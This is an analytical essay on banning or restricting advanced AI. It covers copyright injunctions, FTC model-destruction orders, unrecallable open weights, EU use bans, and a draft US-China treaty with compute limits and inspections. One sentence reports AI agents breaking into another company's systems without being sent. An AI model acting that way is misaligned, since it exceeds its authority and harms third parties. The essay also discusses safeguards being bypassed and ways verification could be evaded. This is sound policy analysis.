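The court has consolidated the studios' cases, which are still at the evidence-gathering stage. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an arrangement under which Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The lawyers can then search the copies for their clients' films. The court has not yet ruled on whether the training was fair use.

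### Filters, retraining or closure

The studios asked for damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. Disney and Universal listed about 150 works in their complaint, so they could win at most about $22.5 million for those, which a company with Midjourney's revenue could pay. The injunction they requested would matter more. It would stop Midjourney from infringing their copyrights, including by offering its image or video service without adequate measures to protect those copyrights. Under that wording, Midjourney could keep its service running and its models unchanged if it added effective filters.

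Such filters would have to do more than block the word "Superman", because a user can describe a flying man in a blue suit and red cape instead. Midjourney would also have to check the finished pictures, and would probably refuse some lawful ones, just as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 refused harmless programming requests. The service would have to close only if Midjourney couldn't satisfy the court or the judge imposed a much broader order.

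A ruling that the training itself was illegal would be far more serious. Filters don't undo copying done during training, and the evidence from versions 4 through 8 probably covers everything Midjourney now sells. The company might have to buy licences or retrain on pictures it had permission to use. Even then, an American judge would not grant an injunction automatically. Under the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the studios would have to show that money could not make up for their injury, and the judge would weigh the hardship on each side and the public interest. A judge might reasonably decide that a licence fee would be enough.

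American copyright law also allows a judge to order the destruction of illegal copies and of "articles" used to reproduce them. Whether a model counts is disputed. Its weights are numbers that do not look like pictures, but some models can reproduce a few of their training images almost exactly. Orrick found it plausible that an image model contains the artists' works in some form. In November 2025, an English judge held that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy because it did not store the works, though Getty Images obtained permission to appeal. The same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised.

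No American court is known to have ordered a company to destroy a general-purpose model over copyright, though The New York Times has asked for this in its case against OpenAI. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The music generator Suno agreed in a November 2025 settlement with Warner Music to retire its existing models once it had replacements trained on licensed music. A similar settlement may be the most likely way for Midjourney's current models to be withdrawn, because the studios suing it would gain more from licensing fees than from shutting it down.

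### Orders to destroy a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models on other grounds. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company used its customers' photographs to develop face recognition and misled them about when it did so. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs and the face-recognition models developed with them.

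A year later, the FTC and the Justice Department settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They accused WW of collecting children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC did not have to show in either case that the model was dangerous. It reasoned that a company should not keep a product made from data it had no right to use, because otherwise a fine would just be the price of the data. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, want superintelligence destroyed because of what it can do. A company under an FTC order may build an equally capable model from lawful data. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already trained its newest face-recognition model without Ever users' photographs, so it lost its old models but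 stayed in business.

The two models the FTC targeted were small by today's standards, and the companies had agreed to the terms. An order against GPT-6.2 Astra would destroy a model that cost far more to make, even if only a tiny part of its training data was illegal. Training spreads the influence of each picture or text across the model's weights, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to remove it without retraining. A judge would have to choose between an order far out of proportion to the violation and one that let the company keep some of the benefit of the illegal data.

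### Why nobody can recall Stable Diffusion 1.5

Midjourney has never published its weights. If a court ordered it to withdraw version 8.2, the company could delete the files, and only pictures that users had saved and any stolen copies of the model would remain. Stability AI, which the artists sued in the same case, could not comply so fully. It and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion in 2022, so people who have copies could go on using the model.

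Stable Diffusion 1.5 has gone through something like a recall. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published this version in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to pictures. Stability AI and its partners had used parts of this collection to train Stable Diffusion. The Stanford researchers urged websites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless the models had safeguards.

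Runway took down its copy of the model in August 2024. By then people had downloaded the model millions of times and made many adapted versions, and other users soon put identical copies back on Hugging Face. An injunction would have done little more, because it binds only the company named in it and those who act together with that company. It would not bind a student in Jakarta who had saved the file two years earlier. Officials could order Hugging Face to remove every copy it hosts, which would at least make the model harder to find, but they couldn't delete copies on computers they don't know about.

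The EU's rules on intimate images require only corrections that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and they specifically mention open-source releases. A provider that runs its generator on its own computers can watch for misuse and repair a filter the same day, but for open weights, the safeguards that matter most are those the developer builds in before publication, such as removing sexual images from the training data. A separate filter that users can switch off in a minute would probably fail the test, because switching it off is hardly a significant technical modification.

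Once a model has been published, governments can only regulate the people who hold copies. In 2025 Britain's government proposed making it an offence to possess an AI tool made for generating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police could enforce this when they seize a computer for another reason, and it may deter some people from keeping such a tool. Ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion would remain legal.

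### Banning the use but not the ability

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped create the EU's ban on undressing apps, wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The final law is more modest and expressly allows companies to keep developing systems that are technically able to make such images. Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology.

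Critics of use bans can fairly object that a model can still do what is banned for anyone who gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's within days of its release, and people who use open weights may face no safeguards at all. To remove the ability itself, a legislator would have to require image generators that cannot draw a naked body, or cannot draw a real person.

Stability AI tried to limit what its model could generate by filtering explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and many stayed with version 1.5. The EU's approach allows artistic nudes, medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms, which require much the same ability as making abusive images.

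The EU is probably right to accept that some people will evade its law on image generators. Each abusive picture can seriously harm the person in it, but a law that prevents most of them is still worth having. Philipp Hacker, a professor of digital law, expects the law to make this material harder to create and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. The same reasoning fails for an AI that could help someone make a virus capable of killing millions, because a single success would be a catastrophe and a fine is unlikely to deter a person planning mass murder.

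Use bans also assume that somebody is using the system. A deployer breaks the EU's rule on intimate images only by using AI in order to make them. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, no employee had sent them there, so a rule about the user's purpose would have applied to nobody. The EU's test for providers would fit better, because it requires developers to guard against foreseeable outcomes whatever their customers intend. Legislators could write a similar duty for hacking by AI agents now that it has happened several times. For superintelligence, developers would have to install safeguards against behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and regulators could not reliably tell whether those safeguards were adequate.

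## Could a worldwide ban on superintelligence be enforced?

If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right that a single one, built anywhere, could kill people everywhere, the ban would need nearly every government to take part, and each would want proof that the others were complying. By contrast, Italy could block ChatGPT without any other country's help, and the EU can fine the seller of an undressing app whatever other governments do.

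### Why one country's ban is not enough

In their draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These figures measure how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how much further it is from there to superintelligence.

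On this argument, a national ban delays superintelligence briefly and then leaves the outcome to whichever country kept developing it. The ban could still be useful as a first step towards a coalition, as in Miotti's plan.

### Why the plans depend on chips

Progress in AI comes mainly from computing power, algorithms and data. A researcher can carry an algorithm in her head, and data sets are easy to copy. Computing power is the easiest of the three for governments to control, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make.

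Few companies can produce AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines these factories need to print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips also need. Inspectors at a small number of sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they left the factory. This may become harder because China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

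Large data centers are also difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

An agreement would have to track where chips went and who used them for as long as the chips worked, because American export controls show that counting chips at the factory is not enough. Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centers, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026, as Lau and colleagues report. A week later the department added Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its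 trade blacklist. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Governments can also change their minds about what to restrict. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia later halted its shipments of the H200, one of the approved models.

### The American data center bill

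In March 2026, six months before he introduced his bill on superintelligence, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214. It would restrict computing power by stopping companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. It has not become law.

The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site with more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks. Twenty megawatts is enough to power roughly fourteen thousand H100s. The second test doesn't mention AI, so it could also stop work on a large supercomputer for weather forecasting.

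The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to approve AI products before release, for example, and protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities could reject them. Many of these conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence, and some people would support the bill only because of them.

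The moratorium has a large gap as a way to prevent superintelligence, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. By Lee's calculation, the largest of these could repeat GPT-4's training many times a month. The bill would limit how fast American computing power grew without restricting how developers used it.

Sanders's bill also tries to deal with other countries by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Its findings quote Amodei, who said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries also slowed down, and report a similar statement by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The export ban would put pressure on countries that buy American chips, but much less on China, which has its own chipmakers and already faces export controls.

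### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge. Representatives of the two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under it would run inspections and keep the rules up to date. Other countries would join as members and could later gain seats on the Council.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to apply this definition, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the problems with definitions in the American and British bills, but it means a company could break the treaty by developing a harmless model.

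The limit on new training, 10^24 operations, is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill and would prohibit retraining GPT-4 or any model on its scale. People could still fine-tune GPT-4 with up to 10^23 operations, about half a percent of what its training took. A developer seeking approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only approved methods. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing before the training began. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

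Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and place it in a declared facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners would keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data center and use it remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to carry out 10^22 operations and two years to carry out 10^24, so someone who stayed within the size limit could not easily break the training limit.

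At declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the computations the owner reported. Slow connections between chips would also make forbidden training harder, because chips exchange far more data during training than when running a finished model. The owner would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check adequately.

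The draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that avoid monitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

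If a government suspected another of hiding something, it could request a challenge inspection, and the other country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. This process has a serious weakness because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the Council has only two members, the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. The negotiators could fix this by taking away a country's vote on inspections of its own sites, although both governments might refuse to sign such a treaty.

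Members of the treaty could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A country that left the treaty could still face these measures. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its chip clusters or make them unusable.

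Threats to bomb data centers would be most credible against small countries. An airstrike on a data center in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, and the draft treaty's provision that members should not treat such attacks as provocations would help little once one of the two had decided to cheat. Compliance by these two countries, which would be in charge of the treaty, would depend mainly on each believing that the other would discover a violation early enough to respond.

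### Why a fixed compute limit becomes too high

Developers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from research on language models that it falls threefold each year. A fixed compute limit that is strict enough today will therefore become too loose.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 operations today and governments set the limit there. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will be 10^24 divided by r^t after t years. The limit becomes ten times too high when r^t equals 10, so t = log 10 / log r. That takes about 2.1 years if r is 3 and about 1.3 years if r is 6.

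| Years after governments set the limit | Operations needed if the requirement falls 3-fold a year | Operations needed if it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 1.7×10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 2.8×10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 4.6×10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^22 | 7.7×10^20 |

After a little over four years at the slower rate, developers could reach the same capability with 10^22 operations, for which the draft requires no approval. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about a week.

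The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The rules would soon apply to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

They therefore want to slow the fall itself by restricting research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort people put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort dropped to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would take about 21 years to become ten times too high. This calculation is optimistic. Scher calls his figure speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion to effort.

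The yearly rate is also only an average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery by a few people working in secret could make the limit too high almost immediately. However, Scher cites evidence that several of the most important improvements have a different effect in small training runs than in large ones. If they help small runs less, small clusters would become dangerous more slowly than the table indicates.

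### What inspectors could check now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, has also published a survey of ways governments could check each other's compliance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programs, which have been used in other fields for decades, would also be easy to introduce, and Scher says the same of ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees of each company.

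Most technical methods for enforcing a ban are not ready. Chips could report their own location, but only if nobody can tamper with them or steal the secret key that identifies each one. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. They also like the idea of limiting the connections between chips, which would need only minor changes to existing technology. It is harder to prove that a data center has reported everything it did. Inspectors would have to repeat some of its work on computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and nobody has built such a facility.

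Scher's later study covers 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research. One of the most useful would be to review every large training run for methods that had not been published before the ban. This would prevent people who made a discovery in secret from using it on the big, monitored clusters. AI programs could do most of the reviewing and report only suspicious code, which would protect companies' secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had tricked the reviewing program.

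Other methods would intrude on people's work and private lives. Governments could require monitoring software on researchers' computers, or make them work in secure rooms without their phones. They could also use lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. To detect forbidden research done with a chatbot, inspectors might need software that reads everything users type and the model answers. A government could use the same software to find its critics. Scher warns that officials could misuse such powers for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could concentrate power even more, perhaps in one to ten people. That risk is a reason to accept some surveillance if it prevents superintelligence, but it would not reassure someone who expected the surveillance to fail.

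Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. He cites research that found developers had created around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers often need larger experiments to test whether an idea works at scale, and those would be easier to detect, but the early stages of forbidden research could probably stay hidden.

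AI systems that do research make a ban harder to enforce. A secret project run by people needs skilled researchers, any of whom might talk to a foreign government. If AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher and colleagues left existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's November 2026 estimate that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI makes that decision harder to defend. Scher and colleagues had warned that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what developers trained. That would require monitoring users' conversations.

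Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they were determined enough. In June 2026 Scher was still unsure how easy it would be to verify restrictions on research. These conclusions are compatible because chips are easier to inspect than ideas. Both studies come from an institute that wants a ban, so it has more reason to overstate what inspectors could do than to understate it. Its doubts about research therefore deserve particular attention.

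### China and secret projects

The most common objection to a worldwide ban is that China would sign it and then cheat. President Trump objects even to slowing down, and said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty would give up the American lead in AI. If China then broke the treaty with a hidden data center, the United States could fall behind.

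Supporters of a ban point to the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while each suspected the other of planning to cheat. They didn't have to trust each other, because each could check the most important facts for itself. They promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated former production sites, where inspectors could weigh lorries leaving the gates and x-ray some of them. Under the START I treaty of 1991, which cut the number of long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

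The comparison with nuclear arms control is helpful for large data centers, which inspectors could count much as they counted missile sites, but less so for research, because an inspector at a factory gate can't tell what a researcher has worked out on a small cluster at home. A ban on superintelligence would also have to be much stricter. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, a few hidden ones would have made little difference to the balance, but one hidden superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the ban. Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty could not allow even one failure. They also say that the earlier treaties show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. The wider record of technology bans is mixed. North Korea, for example, left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons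 and then tested a bomb.

A government's willingness to cheat would depend largely on what its leaders believed about superintelligence. Leaders who thought it would kill everyone, including them, would gain nothing by building it in secret, but leaders who thought they could control it might see a secret project as a way to dominate every other country. This applies to American leaders too, and China would have its own reasons to suspect them. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

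A treaty might slow superintelligence down even if someone cheated. A secret project would have fewer chips than an open one, could not publish or recruit freely, and would risk exposure every time it grew. But it might be less careful, because outside experts could not examine its work. Scher and colleagues accept that if governments discovered such a project late, they might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the ban to build superintelligence themselves. The possibility of cheating is therefore a strong argument against relying on a treaty for decades without better ways to find hidden chips, but a weaker one against a treaty meant to gain a few years, since the alternative is that both countries keep racing openly.

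### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues describe one way the American and Chinese governments could move toward the draft treaty gradually, in six stages. In the first, the two countries' leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals and similar targets with AI. In the second, the governments would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their data centers each year and give notice of very large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty is the fourth stage. The last two stages are for working out how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

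The two countries have taken a few of the early steps since September 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A White House fact sheet calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (quoted in The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

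The term "super intelligence" is misleading here, because it is just Trump's name for AI. China's official text is almost identical to the American one but has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The governments have therefore agreed to discuss all kinds of AI, and neither has accepted that machines more capable than people need a separate rule.

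The September announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share, as the Greek news site InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such exchanges would give inspectors useful practice, but sharing testing methods is much easier than letting a rival examine a model.

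Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

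BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. Neither government has announced a limit on training, a shared register of chips or visits by inspectors, all of which the draft treaty would need.

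At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to make more of its own chips in factories that foreign inspectors don't visit. If the two governments ever want a worldwide ban, they will have to persuade each other to open such factories to inspectors.

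## Is trying to ban advanced AI like trying to ban the weather?

Some opponents of a ban think AI will keep advancing whatever governments decide. To them, a law against superintelligence would be about as useful as a law against rain, so the details of chips and inspections hardly matter.

### Canute, mathematics and a flood

Worstall explicitly compares AI to the tide in *Bernie Sanders seems to be missing the point here*, a post for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. Sanders had called for action to slow AI down, which reminded Worstall of King Canute ordering the tide to stop. In Worstall's telling, Canute knew the tide would come in and wanted to show his courtiers that a king's orders have limits. Worstall thinks politicians are in the same position because "AI will work itself out as AI will work itself out".

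A columnist in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, compared AI to a flood. The columnist pictured Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, with "their fingers in the dyke", trying to hold back an unstoppable idea.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, compares AI to mathematics instead. "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips," he wrote in 2024, as quoted in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024). The point is similar to that of the weather comparison, since legislatures can't change mathematical facts either.

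These comparisons to nature are figures of speech. Worstall's actual reasons are that everyone everywhere is racing to develop AI, and that Chinese models already achieve 90 to 95% of the output of American ones with much less energy. He argues that programmers who are short of computing power write more efficient code and get the same results. Other opponents simply say that AI will keep advancing. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Statement on Superintelligence an "ultimately futile attempt to halt the march of technological progress". Raus (2026) writes in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that AI will become more capable "whether Washington is prepared for it or not".

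### What a law actually forbids

Taken literally, the argument is that nobody controls the development of AI, and nobody can forbid something that nobody controls, so a ban on advanced AI would have no effect.

People control the development of any particular AI model, as they can't control the weather. Engineers employed by a company train the model in a physical building, on chips that somebody bought, and their managers can stop the work. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says his company delayed the launch of its Muse model for months on safety grounds. Andreessen himself writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology".

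A superintelligence that had escaped its makers might be beyond anyone's control, like the weather, and Miotti defines the term that way. But the ban he wants is on building one, which is something people would do.

A law can also forbid something that nobody controls as a whole. Nobody controls the crime rate, but every country forbids theft, because a law against theft applies to individual thieves. Such a law can be worth having even though thefts continue.

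Governments already have laws about changing the weather. From 1967 to 1972, the United States secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Partly in response, governments negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. Its members promise not to make hostile use of techniques that deliberately alter the environment if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The treaty restricts what governments do to the weather, so an air force could violate it by trying to steer a hurricane at a neighbouring country. It still allows peaceful rainmaking.

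Some American states have gone further. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of chemicals into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. Florida passed a similar law in 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. As far as is known, neither state had a project to cool the planet when it passed its law, so both laws forbid something before anyone has tried it there.

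Amodei answered Andreessen's version of the argument at a conference by saying that everything can be described as mathematics. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, and added that by this logic nobody should have feared Hitler. Lawmakers routinely forbid particular uses of things they would never ban in general, such as using chemistry to make a bomb or arithmetic to falsify accounts. Still, Andreessen has a point about some proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods, and much of that research is mathematics.

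### Would competition make it certain anyway?

Opponents of a ban have a better argument that does not depend on AI being a force of nature. Companies and governments choose what they do, but each fears that a rival will go ahead. If enough of them would rather win a race than lose it, somebody will build superintelligence even though everyone involved could have refused. Raus makes this argument when he says that a ban would hold America back while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept developing AI. He also writes that a ban would stop AI models from improving altogether. He presumably means American models, in which case the ban would work in America, though it would fail abroad.

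The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) cites the historian Niall Ferguson's warning that two simultaneous arms races make AI hard to control. It concludes that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail. This claim is more modest than Worstall's. A government can reasonably attempt something that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, but it has no reason to attempt the impossible.

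Whether a race is unavoidable depends on what the racers expect to win. Grace (2022), founder of the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does, because it gains nine units if the other holds back and avoids a loss of ten if the other builds.

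Grace then supposes that building might destroy what both players own. If the chance of this is 50%, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, because the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from catastrophe cancel out, leaving only the cost of building. That is worse than the zero each player gets if neither builds. If both build, each loses six on average, but a player who holds back while the other builds loses ten, so each should do whatever the other does.

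The same reasoning works for any probability of catastrophe, p. A player who builds while the other holds back has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, which is above zero only if p is less than 45%. If the other player builds, building too is better than holding back as long as p is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player will build only if the other does.

Grace warns that she made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on her assumption that extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it were ten times worse, a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worth 9 − 110p, and going first would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A leader who agreed with Hinton would race under Grace's original numbers, but would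 hold back under the harsher ones as long as the rival did. Each side would still build if it expected the other to, so a great deal depends on whether each can check what the other is doing.

In a more detailed model, Grace found a case in which a player should not race even against a rival racing at full speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of each player's safety work spills over to the other. Working only on safety is the better choice because it makes the likely winner less dangerous. Other settings in the model favour speed. Competition therefore doesn't make a race certain, though it could make one likely if leaders think the risk is small or cannot see what their rivals are doing.

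Some people in the industry also think the outcome isn't fixed. In November 2026 Meta's Alexandr Wang announced that superintelligence was "arriving", but in the same post he called it "lazy" to treat its arrival as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop.

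O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds it suspicious that the loudest predictions about superintelligence come from the people building the systems, and calls them "politics masked as predictions". A self-serving prediction can still be correct. But predictions also affect the race to build superintelligence, because a company that is sure its rivals will build it has one more reason to build it first.

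### Technologies that people gave up

Grace thinks there are many valuable technologies that people could have developed but didn't, which would count against the claim that competition makes every such technology inevitable. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans, all of which she believes people have pursued much more slowly than they could have. She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She is guessing at the economic value of these technologies, and she was looking for examples of restraint. A fair test also has to include famous failures such as Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, to which Andreessen has compared AI regulation, as Fortune (2023) reported.

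| Ban | Did the thing exist? | Money at stake | How easily could others see a breach? | Did the ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States, 1920 | Yes | A major industry | Easily in a bar, hardly at all in a home | No, repealed in 1933 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 treaty | Yes | Little outside military budgets | With great difficulty | In most countries, but not in the Soviet Union |
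| CFCs, 1987 treaty | Yes | Billions of dollars a year | Fairly easily, from air samples | Yes, with some cheating |
| Human cloning, national laws from the 1990s | No | Probably little | With difficulty before a birth | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Heritable gene editing, national rules | No | Possibly a lot in future | With difficulty before a birth | Mostly, with one known breach |

The most worrying precedent for a ban on superintelligence is the treaty against biological weapons, because the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale and its rivals could not prove it. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.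 Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

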